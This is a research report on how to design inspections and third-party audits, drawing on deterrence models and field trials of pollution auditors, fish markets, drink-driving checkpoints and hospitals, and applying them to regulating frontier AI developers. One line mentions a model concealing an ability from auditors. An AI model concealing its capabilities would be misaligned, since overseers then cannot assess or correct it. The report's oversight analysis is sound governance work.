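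Inspectors also weaken deterrence when they wrongly penalise companies that complied, because companies then benefit less from complying. If this happens in one inspection in ten, the inspection rate has to rise from 20% to 25%. An auditor who makes her tests stricter to catch more violations may therefore gain less than she expects.

p, d and F enter the condition in the same way, so doubling any of them has the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still puts detection ahead of penalties. That order makes sense because automated checks could raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost, and because finding a fault lets someone fix it, while a fine only punishes it. In the paper's example, an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control she examines. She catches a given fault 32% of the time in one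 audit and about 69% of the time over three annual audits, provided she makes a fresh selection each year. If she always examined the same eight, a fault in one of the other twelve could stay hidden indefinitely.

### What a random sample can find

Much of an audit is a search through records, so the chance of detecting a breach depends on how many the auditor reads. Suppose 5% of a developer's records of model use show that somebody used a model before its tests were complete. The chance that 60 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so a sample of 60 catches at least one breach about 95% of the time. A sample of that size works about as well for a large company with 100,000 records as for a small one with 2,000.

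Rare breaches are much harder to find. If only 1% of the records are bad, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would need to sample about 300 to raise that to 95%. Sampling is close to useless for finding a single forbidden experiment among a million requests.

Advance notice makes a sample less likely to include a bad record, even if the auditor draws it on the day of the visit. If staff use the warning to doctor half of the bad records, a 95% chance of drawing at least one falls to 78%. If they doctor nine-tenths, it falls to 26%. The auditor should get a copy of the records, or a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, before anyone learns that she is coming.

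### Random visits and regular reviews

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a company that profits from its reputation for quality and a regulator that pays for each inspection. If the company knows the date, it can work hard just before the visit and relax afterwards, which the paper calls "window dressing". If the regulator cares only about incentives, the best plan is to keep the chance of a visit the same every day, however long ago the last one was. Unannounced visits lose some of this benefit if they follow a pattern. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi) found that American nursing homes slack off after each inspection.

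Regular reviews are better than random ones if the regulator mainly wants information, such as whether a hazard has developed. A random visit might come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn. When incentives and information both matter, the best plan is to leave a company alone for a set period after each inspection, then inspect some companies as soon as that period ends and the rest at random times afterwards.

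That quiet period would be risky with a frontier developer, which might finish training a much stronger model the week after a visit. It would make more sense to schedule a review for every new model and add random visits in between.

### When it is better to announce the target

Unannounced inspections may deter nobody if the regulator spreads them too thinly. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, developed this idea with the example of police trying to stop speeding, then applied it to school exams. Pupils who find learning very hard may give up on a test that could cover anything, so Lazear concluded that teachers should tell these pupils exactly what it will cover.

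The same logic applies to safety rules. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million from breaking each of ten rules, with F and d as before, and the regulator can check one rule a year. If the regulator chooses secretly from all ten, each has a 10% chance of being checked. That is half of what deterrence requires, so the developer breaks them all. If the regulator instead names five rules and secretly checks one of those, each of the five has a 20% chance, and the developer obeys those five even though the number of checks is the same. If the regulator could make two checks a year, choosing secretly from all ten would protect them all, whereas naming five would lead the developer to break the other five.

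Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) found a similar result for policing in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. In their example, half of a town's 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. Half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, and 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 tempted people with blue eyes commit crimes.

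Crackdowns like this work when moderate checking deters few people but heavy checking deters many. If the first few checks deter the most people, checking everyone at the same rate works better. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police never need to divide people into more than two groups, one watched closely and the other lightly or not at all.

They tested their theory with data from Belgium, where police announced which stretch of motorway they would watch and in which six-hour period, but normally hid the radar machine. The announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by between 2% and 19%, depending on the road and the statistical method. These effects are modest, given that the announcements raised a driver's chance of being monitored from about 1 or 2% to more than 20%.

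The theory assumes that people can't move from the watched group to the other one, as when the groups are defined by eye colour. A developer, however, can easily change which rule it breaks. If the regulator announces a year of security checks, managers may move staff from testing to security. The regulator could concentrate on particular companies instead, but if it watched two of six developers closely, the other four could take more risks. The police in the model only want to minimise the number of crimes, whereas a single violation by an unwatched developer might matter more than all the rest.

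Lemos and Stein (2010) propose announcing a different kind of target, the worst offender. If the police stop only the fastest car, every driver has a reason to be slower than somebody else, so traffic slows down overall. They call this "cascaded retreat". A regulator could likewise promise to investigate the developer with the weakest safety testing. But it would need comparable information about every developer, and six companies could agree to be equally lax much more easily than thousands of drivers could.

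Announcing which violations an audit will look for is worthwhile if the regulator lacks the resources to deter every violation, companies cannot easily switch to a different violation, and the announcement does not help them hide the evidence. Even then, the regulator can keep the date of the audit secret.

### What makes an auditor report honestly

All of these calculations assume that the auditor reports what she finds. If the developer chooses and pays her firm, an honest report may cost the firm a client. Let V be the value of keeping the client, q the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L what the firm would lose if that happened. A false report is worth V − q × L on average, so honesty pays if:

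**q × L ≥ V**

If V is $10 million and L is $30 million, the chance of exposure, q, must be at least one in three. That is high when the developer holds nearly all the evidence and a false report would come to light only through a leak, an accident or another audit. The calculation assumes that the client is sure to leave after a critical report. If the chance of leaving were only 50%, the required q would fall to one in six.

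Several reforms could change these numbers:

| Reform | Effect on the condition | Worked example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Lowers V | If V falls to $1 million, q need be only one in thirty | The firm may hope to sell the developer other services |
| Fixed fees from a common fund | Lowers V | The developer can't pay more for a kind report | The fee is still worth winning if the developer chooses the firm |
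| Backchecks by a second auditor | Raises q | Repeating 42% of audits, with an 80% chance of spotting a false report, makes q one in three | The two auditors may protect each other |
| Legal liability | Raises L | If L doubles to $60 million, q need be only one in six | A small firm may be unable to pay |

The reforms work much better together. Repeating only 10% of audits would make q 8%, which is far too low when V is $10 million but more than enough if random assignment has already cut V to $1 million. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed several of these terms at once.

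For an unpaid evaluator, V is the value of continued access to the company. L can be smaller than it looks. For example, the FRONTIER Act would largely protect its licensed assessors from lawsuits.

Another way to change V is to give the auditor a different client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. An auditor would keep an insurer's business by being accurate. This arrangement is attractive for ordinary accidents, but an insurer has a financial stake only in the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well such alternatives work.

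An auditor can also be honest but careless. If nearly all developers comply, a thorough audit and a careless one will usually produce the same clean report, so an audit firm saves money by doing less. Backchecks can discourage this, provided they include audits that found nothing wrong.

The deterrence condition should also include the auditor's honesty. If h is the chance that she reports a violation she has detected, the condition becomes p × d × h × F ≥ g. If she reports only half of what she finds, the regulator has to double the inspection rate from 20% to 40%. If she can detect nothing or reports nothing, surprise inspections don't deter violations. Surprise might raise h a little, because it is harder to leave out of a report something that three inspectors saw on the day than a discrepancy between two files.

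### Where the models break down

A company can respond to p, d and F only if it has some idea what they are. The European Commission has not yet fined a developer under its rules for general-purpose models, so developers have to guess. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether an AI company has removed someone's data from a trained model. It assumes that the auditor knows a key technical property of the model, perhaps from an official register, but real regulators will often know less. It isn't clear whether this uncertainty helps regulators or companies, since a nervous company may overestimate the risk of a fine and a confident one may ignore it.

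In the models, a company is also a single, rational decision-maker. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explicitly assumes rationality for its scheme, which relies on making non-compliance unprofitable. But an engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline gets credit for finishing on time, while the shareholders pay the fine. The penalty will affect her behaviour only if her managers make sure it does, and it will not deter someone who doesn't realise she is breaking a rule. Avenhaus found that honest mistakes, such as leaving a monthly ticket at home, made little difference to the results for public transport. They may matter much more at a company whose rules are new and loosely worded.

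Some violations leave almost no evidence. If an auditor cannot tell whether a model is concealing an ability, d is close to zero, and she will learn little even from frequent unannounced visits.

Finally, the deterrence condition includes the violator's gain but not the harm to the public. A moderate fine could deter a violation that might kill thousands of people, as long as the violator had little to gain. But a frontier developer's gains may be enormous. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. With a 20% chance of inspection and a 50% chance of detection, this would deter only violations worth up to $90 million. If releasing a model before a competitor were worth $1 billion, the fine would be too small even if detection were certain. Suspending the model, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, might cost the developer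 more than any fine.

Beyond some point, larger fines don't deter any better, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Fines also come after the violation, which may be too late. A transport company can tolerate some fare dodging, but a regulator can't accept even a small rate of violations if each one could cause a catastrophe. The most important rules therefore need a compulsory check before the developer goes ahead. For example, an outsider might have to confirm that all the tests are complete before employees may use a model. The developer would know when this check was coming, so its value would depend on how easily staff could fake the evidence and whether the checker was willing to refuse approval.

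## What randomised trials found

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which group gets a new kind of inspection or auditor. If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them is probably due to the change rather than to a difference that already existed. The most relevant trials took place in Indian factories, in Chilean fish markets, on roads in Rajasthan and in Danish hospitals. Only the Danish trial compared announced and unannounced visits. The others varied who chose the auditor, the number of inspections, or how easily people could predict them.

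### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose her certificate.

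Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By chance, 240 kept the old system, and for two years the other 233 had a new one with four parts:

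- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- **Backchecks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

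The auditors booked their visits in advance in both groups. The trial is therefore about independence, and the only surprise visits were the backchecks.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck a sample of the plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in 29% of readings.

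The new system reduced these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39% still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement was not simply the result of more honest firms signing up.

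About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, leaving out those also in a separate trial of extra inspections. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

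The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern, since plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when the plant was over the limit by up to half.

The pollution result is less secure than the one about false reports. It depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real, including those plants' past violations. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time if auditors and backcheckers began to collude.

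### Why the trial can't identify the part that worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the comparison measures only the package's combined effect. Measuring each part separately would have required some plants with random assignment alone, others with backchecks alone, and so on. Four parts that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, which would have left about 30 plants for each, too few for useful estimates.

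The parts may also depend on one another, so testing them separately could miss much of their value. Assignment and central payment gave auditors less to gain from pleasing the client, and backchecks made dishonest reports more likely to be exposed.

| Part of the reform | Why it might fail alone | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | If the fee is too low, the auditor still skips the samples | None |
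| Fixed fee from a common fund | Plants still look for a lenient auditor, who keeps the extra money | Firms reported differently under the two systems, so higher income alone is not the explanation |
| Backchecks | Auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency | Tentative: under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent backcheck |
| Bonus for accuracy | It needs backchecks to measure accuracy | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

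The evidence for the bonus is the strongest of these, but the bonus wasn't randomly assigned. All the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. The bonus also can't be the whole explanation, because auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year.

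A government that adopts only one part of the reform should not expect the full 80% reduction. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow a kind of backcheck but let developers choose their assessors. Duflo and colleagues expected backchecks to be a weak incentive when the audited company chooses its auditor, since an auditor who hopes to be rehired would still benefit from being lenient.

### More inspections, chosen at random

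During the same period, the same researchers tested whether the regulator's own staff could reduce pollution by inspecting more often. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the paper by the research centre J-PAL.

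The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly better than the rest. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But the extra inspections did not help the regulator find more of the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. Because the regulator mostly saved its costly penalties for those polluters, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

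The inspectors already had some idea which plants were dirtiest. When they could choose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used the trial data to model these choices, and estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the trial's direct finding that extra random visits did little.

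Random selection sends inspectors to places where they have no reason to expect a problem, but it also stops them from sparing their friends and may uncover violations that nobody suspected. The benefit from finding unsuspected violations could be large if the regulator's suspicions are poorly informed. In Gujarat, the regulator's suspicions were better than chance, though Duflo and colleagues still judged its information to be poor.

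### Random safety inspections in California

Random inspections had a clearer effect on workplace safety in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the state had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

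*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reports a quasi-experiment, which the researchers call a natural field experiment. The state chose workplaces to inspect at random for its own purposes, and the researchers later matched each inspected workplace to another. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, according to the Department of Labor's review of the paper. Matching can only account for differences the researchers have data on. Because the state chose at random, this is a smaller worry than in most studies of inspections, where officials pick the workplaces that already look dangerous.

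The results in California and Gujarat are compatible. The Californian study compared inspection with no inspection, whereas many of the Gujarati plants already had regular visits and the trial added more. A manager may well learn more from a first inspection than from later ones. Neither study varied the amount of notice, so neither can show that surprise caused any of the improvement.

### Fish sellers who learned the timetable

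The best randomised evidence on predictable inspections comes from Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake each September while the fish reproduce. Fish sellers work in groups called circuits, which move between street markets on fixed days of the week. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections by the national fisheries agency in September 2015. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

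In some circuits the inspectors kept to a regular timetable, such as the same weekdays at 9 a.m. In others the researchers varied the days but not the number of visits. Separately, they varied whether a circuit received one or two visits a week. To measure the results, they sent "mystery shoppers" who looked like ordinary customers on about 900 visits to stalls, where they tried to buy hake.

| Type of enforcement | Circuits | Change in stalls selling hake, compared with no intervention | Cost per fish saved |
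|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | 39 | 6 points lower (could easily be chance) | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable days | 44 | 19 points lower | $4.51 |
| Two visits a week | 34 | 7 points lower (could easily be chance) | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | 49 | 16 points lower (borderline) | $4.13 |

Each inspected circuit appears twice in the table, once for its timetable and once for its number of visits. A gap as large as the 13 points between predictable and unpredictable days would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if the timetable made no difference. Unpredictable visits also cost much less per fish saved, even though the agency had to keep inspectors on call.

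The result for frequency is more surprising, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that frequent visits backfired because they taught sellers how to evade the inspectors. But the difference between one visit and two could easily be chance, so it isn't a good reason for a regulator to cut its inspections.

The sellers learned to evade the inspectors. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the price board, and others put fresh hake on ice and said they had caught it legally in August, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were doing one or the other. The mystery shoppers found no hiding or freezing in markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected circuit.

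When visits followed a predictable timetable, sellers had the easier option of selling their hake at another market on another day. The evidence for this is weaker because the agency, not the researchers, chose which of a circuit's markets to visit.

The mystery shoppers found more than the inspectors because nobody knew they were checking. The inspectors arrived in an official role, so even on a surprise visit, sellers could hide the fish from them and still sell it to customers. European officials could likewise use false names to check AI systems on sale.

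The trial lasted a month, so it can't show whether sellers would eventually have adapted to unpredictable visits too. The shoppers couldn't ask how much hake a stall sold without arousing suspicion, so the trial measured how many stalls sold hake, not how many fish they sold, and the costs per fish rest on further assumptions. A campaign to tell shoppers about the ban worked about as well as inspections overall, at a cost of $4.98 per fish. The government later expanded the campaign and made its inspections less predictable, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*.

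### Moving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drivers in Rajasthan, India, adapted in much the same way. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned police stations either to keep their drink-driving checkpoint at the best location or to rotate it among three. They also varied the intensity of the crackdown. The sample was 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*.

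Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The estimates cover the two months of the crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017), *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. Drivers learned where the police were and changed their behaviour. The researchers modelled that learning and concluded that the police should do half of their checks on roads where they expect less drink-driving.

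Surprise may not explain the whole effect, because rotation made the checkpoint harder to predict and also put police on three roads instead of one. Some of the lives saved may have been on roads that a fixed checkpoint would never have covered, even at unpredictable hours. This is less of a problem in the Chilean trial, because its inspectors made the same number of visits under both timetables, although unpredictable visits there could also reach more of a circuit's markets.

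*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, adds an argument for concentrated checks. If people take time to learn where the police are, the police can work intensively in the most productive place until people find out. This resembles the case for announced crackdowns in the theory of Eeckhout and colleagues, except that here the police benefit from people not yet knowing the location.

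### Hospitals with and without warning

Only one of these trials directly compared announced and unannounced inspections, and it found no clear benefit from unannounced ones. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark to take part, and 23 did. Between August 2014 and March 2015, teams of a doctor and a nurse checked the hospitals against 113 indicators of good organisation and patient safety.

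The researchers had to keep some of the visits secret from hospitals that knew about the trial. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it believe the inspection would take place on the two days before. The inspectors kept to that schedule at 11 hospitals and arrived about three months early at the other 12.

The researchers had expected inspectors to find failures in 5% of checks at hospitals warned of the visit and 10% at hospitals that were not. Inspectors actually found failures in 3.5% and 4.0%. After statistical adjustment, the failure rate was 0.6 percentage points higher for surprise visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher. The results were similar for the standards that matter most for patient safety.

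That interval makes the expected five-point difference unlikely, but it does not rule out a useful effect. At its upper end, a surprise visit would raise the failure rate from 3.5% to about 6%, an increase many regulators would consider worthwhile. The interval may also understate the uncertainty. Results from the same hospital were far more alike than the researchers had assumed in planning the trial, so the 16,202 measurements from 23 hospitals contained less information than their number suggests. Also, 22 of the 100 repeated calculations used to estimate the interval produced no result.

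A bigger problem is that managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation. If they didn't prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals, and surprise was unlikely to make a difference. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours that managers had deliberately done nothing, but could not confirm them.

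Even the hospitals surveyed without notice passed 96% of the checks, so hospitals had few failings to hide. Denmark already monitored its hospitals closely, and its accreditation standards were fairly easy to meet. The seven hospitals that declined to take part probably affected the result less, since most of them had a full accreditation survey due straight after the trial.

The trial refutes the claim that unannounced inspections always find more than announced ones. Advance notice weakens an inspection only if those being inspected use the time to change what the inspector will see. They need a motive, something to fix or conceal, and the ability to do so before the visit. The Danish hospitals seem to have had no motive and, for the most part, nothing to conceal.

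The trial's inspectors also reported no shortage of the people or records they needed on surprise visits, and staff at those hospitals reacted well. This is some evidence against the practical objection that the right people and records may be missing when a visit is unannounced, though hospitals are perhaps an easy case because they never close.

Ehlers and colleagues measured what inspectors found on a single visit. They could not test the main argument for making every visit a surprise, which is that hospitals would do better all year. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (2026), the plan for an Australian study, notes that the Danish trial also did not examine hospitals' safety culture. Australia tried out short-notice assessments in 2017 and later made them compulsory for all its hospitals.

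### Which findings apply to frontier developers

Frontier developers are few, large and expert, and the public watches them closely. The Gujarat result on false reports should still apply to them in direction, because it depends on what the auditor has to gain, not on what the client makes. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor has the same power over her as a textile mill does. The effect may not be as large, because Gujarat's audit market was so corrupt that it had a lot of room to improve, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent their results.

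The reform would also be harder to copy for AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and almost any of them could measure smoke from a boiler. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings. Backchecks would work much better for matters of fact than for judgements about a model's risks.

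Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. The White House accord has no penalties, so a critical audit under it might embarrass a developer without changing its behaviour. The EU's fines and its power to withdraw a model are closer to the Gujarati regulator's powers.

With only six companies, a regulator can inspect them all, so the finding that random inspections waste visits matters mainly inside each company, where an auditor may face thousands of test records and dozens of models. She would probably do best to spend most of her time where she suspects a problem and check a random sample for problems she hasn't thought of.

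The trials in Chile and Rajasthan are a good guide to how people respond to predictable inspections. A developer could move a forbidden experiment to a quiet week or to unmonitored computers, much as a fish seller moved to another market. It would probably learn faster, because it has lawyers and engineers who can study the inspectors. But inspectors had to catch the offences in these trials as they happened, since no evidence remained once the fish was sold or the drunk driver got home. At an AI developer, a reliable log would make the timing of a visit matter much less.

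Danish hospitals resemble frontier developers more than fish stalls do, because they are large, full of experts, and used to keeping records and being measured. Making audits unannounced might add just as little at a developer that followed its own rules and kept good logs. However, an AI company facing a real audit could lose customers, investors or permission to release a model, so it would have a reason to prepare that the Danish hospitals lacked. The Danish result therefore doesn't justify always giving developers six weeks' notice.

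The Californian result is the hardest to apply to AI. Injuries are common enough that researchers could detect a 9% difference across 818 workplaces. The harms that matter most in frontier AI are rare or have never happened, and six companies are too few for such a comparison. Researchers could count skipped tests or late incident reports instead, but a drop in these would not prove that a catastrophe had become less likely.

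## Field data on inspections with and without notice

Few regulators let researchers decide whom to inspect and when, so most of the evidence on notice comes from observational studies of inspections that regulators arranged for their own reasons. These studies can cover thousands of inspections over many years, but the sites inspected without notice may have differed from the rest to begin with.

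People often confuse three possible effects of inspections. Inspectors may find more violations when they arrive unannounced. Staff may follow the rules more closely while an inspector is in the building. Staff may also follow the rules all year if an inspector could come at any time. Regulators mainly want this third effect, but most researchers have measured only what inspectors found or how people behaved during a visit.

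### Whether inspectors find more

In Finnish food plants, inspectors gave the top grade on 51% of announced visits but only 38% of unannounced ones, according to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*. Storage hygiene got one of the two lowest grades on 5% of unannounced visits and 0.6% of announced ones. Staff clothing showed a similar gap, and a plant can fix either problem in a morning. However, these are raw percentages. If inspectors made unannounced visits to plants they already distrusted, those plants would have scored worse even with notice. Dairies got slightly more top grades on unannounced visits, so grades aren't always better when plants have notice.

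The economist Matthew Makofske avoided this problem by comparing different inspections of the same restaurant. A health inspector who finishes with one restaurant in a hotel, casino or shopping mall may go on to another, whose staff have probably heard by then that she is on site. His *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (2018) uses such visits to study Los Angeles. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2020) covers Las Vegas, where the records also give the time each inspection began. His *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (2024) examines Maricopa County, Arizona, which replaced surprise visits with scheduled video calls during the pandemic at places such as hospitals and nursing homes.

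| Place and data | How staff knew | Difference in what inspectors found | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: 9,545 inspections of 1,913 food businesses, 2015–2018 | Another business at the site had an inspection the same day | 8% more violations, and 16% more of the most serious kind, when a business had the day's only inspection | Inspectors may return alone to places that did badly last time |
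| Las Vegas: 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants, 2014–2020 | The inspector had already checked another business on site | 21% more penalty points and 31% more critical violations when a restaurant came first | Inspectors may start with the restaurant they suspect, or get tired |
| Maricopa County: scheduled video inspections from May 2020 | The county booked the call in advance | 53% fewer of five violations that inspectors can test for in person or by video | The pandemic may have changed these kitchens in other ways |

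Makofske's checks answer most of these objections. The overall result for Los Angeles hardly changed when he controlled for each business's previous score. That result probably understates the effect, because the records don't show which business the inspector visited first, so some businesses counted as warned had no warning. In Las Vegas, his tests suggested that neither the order inspectors chose nor their fatigue explained the gap.

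In a raw comparison of the Las Vegas data, restaurants inspected first had 46% more penalty points, but the gap shrank to 21% once Makofske compared each restaurant with itself across inspections and allowed for the inspector and the time of day. The Finnish percentages are also raw comparisons, so they may exaggerate the effect of surprise too.

A 21% difference is moderate in practice. The average Las Vegas score rose from 5.7 penalty points to 6.9, and a restaurant normally keeps its A grade with up to 10. The difference came mostly from violations that staff could fix quickly. Makofske found no clear difference in the most serious hazards, which require a restaurant to close immediately. These hazards are rare, and many would take longer to fix than the few hours' warning staff might have.

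Results differed in Dutch nursing homes. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three relevant articles in the earlier literature. They then compared unannounced inspections of nursing homes with later, announced inspections of the same homes. The unannounced visits revealed neither more risks nor different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents received. They also reduced the burden of regulation, presumably because staff had nothing to prepare. Announced visits were better for judging how a home was organised.

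The order of the visits makes this comparison hard to interpret. By the announced visit, inspectors may have known where to look, which would help them find as much as before. But managers had also had time to fix the problems found on the unannounced visit, which would leave less to find. The result does agree with the Danish hospital trial, and a plausible explanation is that a month's notice is too short for a nursing home to fix a shortage of nurses, whereas a kitchen can throw out spoiled food in a minute.

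Notice therefore seems to matter most when it gives staff enough time to fix or hide a problem. With six weeks' notice, an AI developer could complete a skipped safety test but could hardly build a competent security team.

Some food-safety specialists prefer announced visits because they want inspections to teach as well as catch violations. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* concludes that announced inspections appear to help managers take active control of food safety. This argument is reasonable where most violations come from ignorance, but weaker for a frontier developer that wrote its own safety framework and knows what it promised.

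### Behaviour during the visit

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006. It wanted to ensure good care at all times, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied what happened to patients during these visits. Their data, from 2008 to 2012, covered patients at 1,984 hospitals who were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

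"Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals" compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. If the inspections caused the difference, about 290 fewer patients died. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was larger, at 0.38 points, but less certain.

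Barnett and colleagues found that the number of admissions, the patients' characteristics and the procedures they had were similar during inspections and at other times, which suggests that hospitals weren't postponing risky cases while inspectors were there. They also shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the fall in deaths was bigger for the real dates than for 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

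The study did not identify a mechanism. Infections with a common hospital bacterium, deaths after cardiac arrest and two standard measures of patient safety did not differ significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggested that doctors may concentrate better when someone is watching, but the researchers said that finding out which changes in behaviour saved lives would take further analysis.

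Surprise probably had little to do with the fall in deaths during inspections, because staff soon know that inspectors have arrived. A visit booked months ahead might have had the same effect. The study also casts doubt on the Joint Commission's hope of good care at all times. Although hospitals knew that inspectors could come in any week, fewer patients died during actual visits.

Air pollution monitoring provides a clearer test. Many American monitoring sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the next year's dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution near 1,193 of these sites on every day of the six-day cycle between 2001 and 2013. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days.

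Little else runs on a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. A satellite that passes over once each morning gives imprecise measurements, but its errors should not vary with the EPA's monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap there disappeared.

The response was much larger than average when people had more to lose. The gap exceeded 7% if the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, but there was no gap if it had been far below. The EPA penalises whole counties for dirty air, so local governments may have helped to organise the response. They were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitors were running.

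The public timetable seems to have made the air slightly cleaner on the one day in six that was monitored, without making it dirtier on the others. The harm was that officials judged the whole year's air by readings from those cleaner days.

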